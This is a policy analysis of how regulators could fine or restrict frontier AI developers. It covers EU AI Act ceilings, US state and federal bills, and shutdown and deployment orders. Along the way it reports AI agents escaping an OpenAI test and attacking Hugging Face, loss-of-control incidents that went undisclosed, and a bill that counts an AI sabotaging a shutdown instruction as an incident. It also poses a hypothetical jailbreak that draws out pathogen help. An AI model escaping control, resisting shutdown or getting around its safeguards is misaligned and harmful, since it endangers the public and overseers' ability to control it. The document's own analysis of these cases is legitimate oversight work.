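Privacy regulators instead start from the legal maximum. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy authorities, set out a five-step method. The regulator identifies the conduct it is penalising, then picks a starting amount based on the type of infringement, its seriousness and the company's turnover. It adjusts that amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, checks it against the legal maximum, and considers whether the fine is effective, dissuasive and proportionate. The starting amount is up to 10% of the maximum for an infringement of low seriousness,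 10% to 20% for medium seriousness and 20% to 100% for high. In the examples in the board's 2022 draft, according to Data Protection Report, aggravating or mitigating circumstances changed the figure by 10% to 40%.

With a ceiling of $600 million, fines would start at $60 million to $120 million for a medium infringement and $120 million to $600 million for a serious one. The early launch earned the developer a profit of $500 million, so a fine near the bottom of the serious range would leave it with most of that even if the Commission caught every violation.

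Regulators disagree about how predictable the calculation should be. European competition authorities argue, in principles posted by France's Autorité de la concurrence (2020), that companies respond more to fines when they understand how regulators set them. But they say regulators should avoid any automatic formula, because a company that can calculate its fine in advance can treat it as a cost of the violation. Publishing the method while keeping some discretion over the percentages is a sensible compromise, and both sets of guidelines roughly do this.

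Courts can also object if turnover dominates the calculation. German privacy authorities adopted a fining model in 2019 that relied heavily on worldwide turnover, and a German court criticised it the next year, according to Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022). The Regional Court of Bonn objected that such a model punishes large companies too harshly for small violations and small companies too lightly for serious ones, and it cut 1&1 Telecom's fine from €9.55 million to €900,000. Because the criticism concerned how regulators set the fine, it doesn't weaken the case for a turnover-based ceiling. But it suggests that the Commission can't fine a frontier developer 3% of its turnover simply because the developer is big.

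### Ceilings for four developers

The table applies both articles to four hypothetical developers. The last belongs to a technology group with a turnover of $400 billion but itself sells only $1 billion of products.

| Developer | Ceiling for breaking model duties (Article 101) | Ceiling for a banned practice (Article 99) |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue | €15 million | €35 million, or zero if it is a small or medium-sized enterprise |
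| Turnover of $9 billion | $270 million | $630 million |
| Turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $1.4 billion |
| Subsidiary of a large group | $30 million on its own turnover, $12 billion on the group's | $28 billion |

The ceiling of zero comes from a rule meant to protect small firms. Article 99 caps their fines at the percentage of turnover or the fixed amount, whichever is *lower*, and 7% of zero turnover is zero. The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise requires fewer than 250 staff and either low turnover or a small balance sheet. A laboratory with 200 researchers, billions of dollars from investors and no sales could meet it. Article 101 has no such rule, so the same laboratory would still face a ceiling of €15 million for breaking its duties as a model provider.

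### Whether the parent company's turnover counts

For the subsidiary in the table, the Article 101 ceiling is 400 times higher if the group's turnover counts, and the wording leaves room for argument about whether it does. Article 99 bases its ceilings on the turnover of the "undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can consist of several companies, so it normally includes both a subsidiary and the parent that controls it. JD Supra reported that the data protection board's draft guidelines on the GDPR also used the turnover of the whole corporate group. The Court of Justice confirmed this reading of the GDPR in *ILVA* (2025), a case about a Danish furniture chain.

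Article 101 of the EU AI Act refers to the turnover of "providers", and a provider is a particular person or company. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, nevertheless describes the ceiling as 3% of *group* turnover. The purpose of the law supports that reading, because if only the subsidiary's sales counted, a technology group could lower its maximum fine by putting its models in a company that sells very little.

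The wording weighs against using group turnover. Legislators wrote "undertaking" in Article 99 but left it out of Article 101. The 2026 amendments also refer to providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which implies that a provider can be one part of an undertaking. Courts tend to be cautious about reading a penalty more broadly than its text. The Commission still has a reasonable case for using group turnover, but a court could reject it.

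The question often won't arise. Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. If the parent does this itself, its turnover counts on either reading. The dispute matters most when a larger company owns a separately branded laboratory. An outside investor with a minority stake and no control would normally fall outside the undertaking, however much it had invested.

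### Last year's sales as a measure

Turnover from the preceding financial year can be badly out of date for a company that is growing quickly. A developer might have turnover of $9 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $90 billion in 2027. If it broke a safety rule in November 2026, it would have far more to gain from an early launch than it had the year before.

The size of the problem depends on whether "preceding" means the year before the violation or the year before the fine. Competition law uses the year before the fine, and the data protection board does the same for privacy fines. If the Commission follows them, this developer's maximum fine would be $270 million for a decision in December 2026, $1.2 billion in January 2027, and $2.7 billion in 2028. If the year before the violation counts, the maximum would stay at $270 million.

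Using turnover from the year before the decision corrects for growth, but it gives a regulator that acts quickly the weakest sanction. The Commission could more than quadruple the maximum fine by waiting a month. Delay normally weakens a fine, but this developer's maximum would grow much faster than any plausible return on its investments, so a late fine could hurt it more than an early one. A company whose sales collapsed after a scandal would instead benefit from delay.

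Turnover is an even poorer measure for a company funded by investment. A developer might raise $10 billion, train a highly capable model and use it only for its own research. With no sales, it could be fined at most €15 million in the EU. The civil penalties in the American state laws wouldn't apply to it, because its revenue would be below their threshold. This matters because a company could run a dangerous model internally for months before it had any customers.

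Diversified companies have the opposite problem. If group turnover counts, a retailer with a small AI laboratory could face a higher ceiling than a specialist developer with a more dangerous model, simply because of its grocery sales. The Commission could correct for this by choosing a smaller fine, but it can't fine a company with no sales more than the ceiling allows.

### California's alternative: the cost of training

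California's legislature chose a different base for fines in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and at 30% for later ones. Computing power would have been priced at average market rates for cloud services at the time of training, so a developer with its own data centres couldn't claim a lower cost. The penalty would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

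If a developer had trained a model with $500 million worth of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, regardless of the company's sales. The bill covered newly trained models only if their computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fine for these would always have been above $10 million.

The amount spent on the model is a better base for fining investor-funded companies than turnover, because the developer, or someone acting on its behalf, has already spent the money by the time the model exists. The figure also covers only the model that broke the rules, not the rest of the business. It does not depend on which year is used, and a group cannot reduce it by moving the model into a subsidiary.

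For a successful company, though, the training cost is a poor measure of what it stands to gain. A developer that earned $20 billion a year from a model that cost $500 million to train would have risked a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation in California, compared with $600 million in the EU. SB 1047's ceiling for a first violation would have exceeded the EU's 3% only if training the model cost more than 30% of the company's yearly turnover, which for this developer is $6 billion. For a later violation, the threshold would have been 10% of turnover, or $2 billion.

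Training costs can also fall while the danger stays the same. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the maximum fine falls by nine-tenths. In his veto message, Newsom raised a related objection to the whole bill, arguing that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

Legislators can combine bases. The EU already takes the higher of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, and it could add a share of the training cost as a third figure. If that share were 10%, as in SB 1047, the ceiling for a developer with no revenue and a $500 million training run would rise from €15 million to $50 million, while the ceiling for the developer with $20 billion in turnover would stay at $600 million. This would help with companies that have no sales, but the ceiling would still be too low for the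 others. In the worked example, with a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, the fine had to exceed $5 billion, or 25% of turnover. To deter that developer by fines alone, the EU would have to raise its percentage more than eightfold or become much better at catching violations.

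## The case for modest penalties, voluntary commitments and existing law

American legislators have chosen far smaller penalties than the EU. SB 53 allows a court to impose up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's SB 315 also allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The White House relies on voluntary agreements with developers and on general laws that predate frontier AI.

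Defenders of this approach expect most of the pressure on a frontier developer to come from customers and the press once it has to publish what it finds, from regulators it wants to stay on good terms with, and from lawsuits under ordinary law when it does real harm. Their case therefore doesn't depend on a $3 million penalty being a strong deterrent.

### How New York cut its fines

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with much higher maximum penalties, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* said the higher figure had "meaningful deterrent power". Governor Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, she negotiated the changes to align the law with California's. Pozza and colleagues report that the lower maximums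 became law on 27 March 2026.

The maximum penalties apply to each violation, so they can add up. A developer that skipped five promised tests might owe $5 million in California. In New York it might owe $13 million, if a court treated the last four as later violations. Both sums are far below the $500 million that the early launch earned in the worked example.

### Why heavy fines may not suit new rules

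Nobody yet knows which tests reliably show that a model is dangerous. For now, the state laws depend on what developers promise in their safety frameworks, and heavy fines would encourage them to promise less.

Suppose a framework contains 50 commitments, and each year the developer has a 1% chance of accidentally breaking each one. It should expect to break one every two years. If the state caught every breach and imposed the maximum fine, a $1 million maximum would cost the developer an average of $500,000 a year, and a $600 million maximum would cost it $300 million. A company facing the larger figure would have its lawyers cut the framework down to a few commitments it could hardly fail to keep.

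These figures exaggerate the effect, because no sensible regulator would fine every honest mistake at the maximum. The argument is also weaker against the EU's rules, under which a developer has to evaluate its most capable models whatever its framework contains. And some duties are clear enough that a developer knows whether it has met them, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours of learning about it or not lying about a test result. Legislators could attach large fines to those duties without giving developers a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

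Bad publicity can cost a company far more than the state penalties. If news of a failed safety test drove away customers who provided 1% of a developer's $20 billion annual revenue, it would lose $200 million a year, or 200 times California's maximum penalty. Banks and hospitals have their own reasons to avoid a careless supplier. Anyone who sues the developer can also use its published statements against it.

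This pressure works best when customers themselves are in danger. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customer data or services, so its customers had little selfish reason to leave. Most of the people a biological weapon might kill would also have no connection to the company whose model helped make it.

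### The White House accord

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Trump administration treats voluntary guidance and enforcement of existing laws as sufficient. The administration's main agreement with developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Donald Trump signed with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

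The signatories promised four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company will monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

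On paper this goes further than most of the state laws, since only Illinois requires an independent audit, and not until 2028. Companies can also change a voluntary scheme quickly if an audit method proves useless, while legislators may take years to amend a statute. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A defender of the accord can therefore treat it as a trial in which companies find out what works before Congress makes it compulsory.

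A trial is only useful if someone outside the companies can see the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, so a company could choose an undemanding evaluator and still keep its promise. The accord also has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

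An earlier federal scheme has the same weakness, because customers and journalists can't punish a company for a bad result they never hear about. Newsday reported that Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets the government examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent the president a coalition letter asking him to publish the still-confidential framework for these reviews.

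Still, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Consumer protection laws forbid companies to mislead the public, so a developer that advertises an independent audit and never commissions one may break the law even if no statute required the audit. The accord would be harder to enforce this way because it calls for "robust" internal controls, and a court would struggle to decide whether a company's controls were robust.

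### Persuasion before punishment

The fullest theory of why regulators should start gently comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that companies obey rules for different reasons. Some calculate what they can get away with and will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion. Others want to behave responsibly, and a regulator that treats them as crooks may destroy the goodwill that made them comply. Since a regulator can't reliably tell the two apart, it should try persuasion first and escalate if that fails.

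Ayres and Braithwaite drew the sanctions as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator talks to the company. The higher levels are, in order, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

Part of the reasoning comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who analysed enforcement as a repeated game. In any one year, a company saves money by evading the rules while the regulator is lenient. But the regulator can respond with years of strict enforcement. Suppose compliance costs a developer $20 million a year, and strict enforcement would add $30 million a year in inspections, legal fees and penalties. A developer that is sure to be caught will comply, because one year of strict enforcement costs more than a year of evasion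 saves.

The result changes if a violation is worth $500 million, like the skipped safety test. For a company that can earn 15% a year on its money, paying an extra $30 million a year forever, starting next year, is equivalent to losing $200 million today, which is too little to deter it. Strict enforcement would have to cost the company more than $75 million a year if it was certain to be caught, and more than $750 million a year if the chance of being caught was one in ten.

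Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion would work better the further a regulator could escalate, so their enforcement pyramid needs severe sanctions, even if regulators rarely use them. Their work therefore only partly supports the American laws, which start gently but leave little room to escalate, since none of them lets the state suspend a developer's right to release models. The EU is closer to the pyramid because the Commission prefers technical discussions but can escalate to turnover-based fines and requests to withdraw a model.

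Ayres and Braithwaite also favoured "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and the state punishes violations. Safety frameworks under SB 53 follow this model but don't need a regulator's approval, which would stop a company from writing itself easy rules.

### What existing law can reach

General law could supply some of the missing upper levels of enforcement. In January 2025, the California Attorney General's Office reminded companies in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Legal Advisories* that the state's consumer protection, civil rights, competition and privacy laws already applied to developing and using AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta made the same point that September, when he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children.

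Bonta left it to OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer, but warned that fines and even prosecution were possible, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). The two officials could also complicate or perhaps block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI announced parental controls two days before the letter. It was also facing a lawsuit from the parents of a teenager who had killed himself, so it's hard to know which pressure led to the controls.

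The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they put speed and profit ahead of users' safety. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, directly concerns the control of frontier models. He alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and allowing its agents into other organisations' systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists software repositories and Australian government websites among the alleged targets. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance,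 a legal term for something that harms a whole community. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. No court has ruled on the claims.

The case covers conduct that SB 53 might not. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone. Bonta can also ask the court to make OpenAI stop the unsafe practices and give up any profits it made from them, neither of which SB 53 provides for.

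The Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted 80 incidents against both, the maximum would be $400,000. But a court may instead count misleading messages, which companies send in large numbers. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations of this law and a related advertising law. A million violations by one OpenAI entity would carry a maximum penalty of $2.5 billion, more than four times the EU's ceiling for a developer with $20 billion in turnover.

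That range, from $400,000 to billions, undermines part of the case for relying on existing law. If heavy fines are unfair when the rules are vague, the same objection applies to a general ban on unfair business practices, which is also vague and could lead to a heavy fine. Public nuisance law is no more predictable. A California appeals court accepted it as a basis for suing makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it in a case against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

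Other states may follow California. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that intruded into other parties' websites, and that attorneys general have generally relied on consumer protection law for AI cases. An official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, is also investigating AI developers.

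The FTC's powers look a little like the pyramid. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't obtain a fine for a first offence. Instead it seeks an order governing the company's conduct. If the company breaks the order, a court can fine it more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. This gives a company the chance to correct its conduct before it faces a fine, but that does little for the public if the first violation was catastrophic.

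Agents create another problem for law that acts after the event. Courts and regulators usually hold companies responsible for dangers they could foresee and control, but an agent chooses its own way of reaching a goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that retrospective oversight becomes an ineffective way to manage this risk. The research, which received funding from Microsoft, focuses on businesses that use AI, and a frontier developer should know much more about its own models. Bonta relies on that knowledge when he argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

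### Whether cooperation produced more information

Supporters of a gentle approach also expect companies to be more forthcoming under it. New York's financial regulator has tried to make early reporting easier by letting developers amend incident reports as they learn more, according to The National Law Review.

The OpenAI investigation gives this argument mixed support. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, although no fine forced it to. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27.

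Bonta also complains that when he used his legal powers, he received "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

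According to Bonta, the larger count came from the official investigation rather than from voluntary disclosure, though a supporter of cooperation could blame the poor answers on the threat of a lawsuit. These are one side's allegations about one company, and the dispute doesn't show what OpenAI would have told a regulator that had promised to be lenient.

### The critics' daily penalties

Critics of this approach think it lets companies decide how much danger the public should accept. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Her organisation wants audits for every frontier developer (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

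Two bills would raise the penalties. One, a New York proposal known as the RAISE Act 2.0, would charge up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to the business news site PYMNTS. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one funded by investors that had no sales. It would also require yearly outside audits, quarterly reports on research done by AI, and officer certification.

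US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

The table shows the most that one continuing violation could cost, and compares the yearly total with a turnover of $20 billion.

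| Proposal | Maximum per day | 30 days | 365 days | Yearly total as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | $1 million | $30 million | $365 million | 1.8% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | $3 million | $90 million | $1.095 billion | 5.5% |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $250,000 | $7.5 million | $91.25 million | 0.5% |

A penalty of $3 million a day would pass the EU's $600 million ceiling for this developer after 200 days, while one of $250,000 a day would take more than six and a half years. The early launch in the worked example was worth about $2.7 million a day, so only the highest of these rates would remove the reason to continue once the state had caught the company. Under the Schatz-Warner bill, the daily penalty would exceed the developer's daily profit only if the developer were committing at least 11 violations at once.

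Daily penalties partly address the worry about punishing honest mistakes. A developer that files a report one day late might owe $1 million, while one that refuses to file it for a year might owe $365 million. Someone who accepts Ayres and Braithwaite's theory could support daily penalties, because a company can limit what it owes by correcting the violation. They work less well when a violation is hard to correct. If a developer skips a test before release and runs it two months later, a court would have to decide whether the violation ended on the day of the release or the day of the test. At $3 million a day, that decision would change the penalty by about $180 million.

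Even the highest rate would not deter a company that thought it was unlikely to be caught. If the violation lasted a full year and the developer put that chance at 10%, its expected penalty would be about $110 million, while it would gain $500 million.

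## The case for restricting or stopping deployment

Losing the right to sell a model can cost a developer more than most fines. The frontier developer in the worked example sells $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. If an order stopped all its sales, the company would lose $600 million in 11 days, which equals the EU's maximum fine for a model provider of its size.

The main argument for restricting or stopping deployment is that it removes the danger. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a fine leaves it on sale while lawyers dispute the amount. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

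A regulator can order a company to restrict or stop deployment without proving fault, but the European Commission must prove fault before it fines a model provider. Such an order also works against a company with no sales, which the EU can fine at most €15 million.

The comparison with fines somewhat exaggerates the developer's loss, because sales are not profit and some customers would switch to the company's older models. Still, developers take the threat seriously. When the Trump administration tried to stop government use of Anthropic's models in early 2026, the company argued that it could lose billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Anthropic had reason to give a high figure, because it had to show serious harm to get an urgent court order.

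### From conditions on use to deletion

The mildest order puts conditions on how people use a model. Most frontier models run on servers their developers control, so developers can change what customers can do without recalling anything. A regulator might require a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens, or identity checks for customers who want help with security research.

An order can also allow access only to certain users, such as vetted laboratories, or delay a release until the developer has finished a test. The American government can already do this informally through its voluntary pre-release reviews. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of export controls backs the arrangement.

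Withdrawal stops further supply of a model, while a recall also applies to customers who already have it. The difference is small for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because customers have no copy. If they have downloaded the weights, a recall depends on their cooperation.

More severe orders reach inside the company. A regulator could suspend training, which stops the developer from making the model more capable, or require it to delete the weights. Deletion is hard to undo if the order turns out to be a mistake, and it destroys evidence that investigators may need. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go beyond orders against single models. They plan a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing "superintelligence", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

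### Article 93 step by step

In the EU, the process normally starts with a request for information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider has complied, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Before any evaluation, the office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

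Article 93 then lets the Commission request action "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. If the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

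In the European Commission's consolidated text, the phrase "serious and substantiated concern" applies only to measures that reduce a risk. Read literally, the text requires the Commission to have stronger grounds for requesting a better filter than for taking the model off the market. A court would probably reject this reading because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a model on weaker evidence than it needs to request a filter.

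The compliance power also doesn't cover Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate the most capable models and secure them against theft. The Commission therefore can't use that power to make a developer run a safety test it has skipped. It could fine the developer, evaluate the model itself, or ask for a restriction until the developer has run the test.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but it need not delay an urgent case to do so. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider avoids an order, and the Commission gets safeguards without having to prove that they are necessary. However, Article 101 expressly provides a fine for ignoring a requested measure and does not mention breaking a commitment. To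 fine a provider for breaking one, the Commission might have to argue that the breach violates the Act in some other way, or start again with a formal request.

Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction. It also gives the Commission no way to switch off a model directly, so a request ultimately depends on the threat of a fine.

### The American proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It defines a catastrophe much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

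The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define the phrase. In federal contracting rules, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

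A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The developer in the worked example could lose 45 days of sales, about $2.5 billion, before a judge considered the evidence. If it defied the order, it would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

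Anthropic's proposal would involve a judge from the start. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argued for a way to "block or deter" models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It suggested several safeguards against overreach, including requiring the agency to go to court. Politico reported on 16 October that the company was circulating a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

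The draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft also appears narrower than Anthropic's framework. One option in the framework would let an agency seek to stop new releases by a developer that had not completed its required evaluations, even if nobody had shown that a model was dangerous. The press reports describe no such power in the draft.

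Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest here because the law would apply to it and the government forced it to suspend two models in June.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Unintended conduct by an AI system would count as an incident if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Some conduct would count even if it caused no harm, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down.

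The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside the bill because it began in a test. The government could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

The most useful part of the Kill Switch Act may be its requirement that developers maintain the technical ability to restrict or shut down their systems, because an order achieves little if the company can't carry it out. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an independent observer present when the shutdown is tested, whereas the bill provides for an audit only after the secretary issues an order.

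In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, and President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules.

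| Proposal | What triggers an order | Who decides | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Commerce secretary | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk at the same thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported |
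| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Homeland security secretary | None stated |
| Senate talks | A model judged unsafe, with no published definition | The government, subject to a court challenge | Undecided |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September. Both House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

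Critics say the thresholds are too high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, but the government could act only on large events.

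These criticisms are weaker than they look, because the figures describe what a model might do. An incident that hurt nobody could still be evidence that the next one might kill hundreds. The bigger gap is that the FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but sets no minimum probability. A secretary who treats a 1% chance as material will issue many more orders than one who requires 30%.

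### One dangerous model under two bills

Suppose a developer releases a model, and two weeks later an independent evaluator finds that certain wording gets past its safeguards and elicits unpublished, expert-level help with growing a deadly pathogen. The evaluator estimates that, if nothing changes, there is a 2% chance that someone will use this help to kill more than 50 people over the next year.

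Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The secretary could issue a provisional order the same day, perhaps one blocking biology questions from customers whose identity the developer had not checked. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

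Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department. The department would then have to sue, and the model could stay as it was until a judge ruled. If that took two weeks, the chance of an attack in that time would be about one in 1,300. Anthropic's framework suggested fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them, but it is unclear from press reports whether the draft includes either.

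The government might also lose in court if a judge finds that the risk was not imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The secretary could argue that the risk is present today, even if an attack is months away. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes the draft's test as a "foreseeable and imminent danger". If the final wording is similar, a judge could decide that a 2% chance spread over a year does not meet the test.

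The bills would differ even more if the model helped with nerve gas instead of a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. The reported draft lists only biological weapons, so the judge could not halt the model for helping with nerve gas, however strong the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act is better suited to the original case because a secretary can impose a narrow restriction quickly. But if the evaluator had made a mistake and the secretary had halted all sales, the developer could lose several weeks' revenue before it reached a court. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would hear the developer's side first.

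### Orders that governments have already issued

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to halt a leading chatbot. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, including better privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

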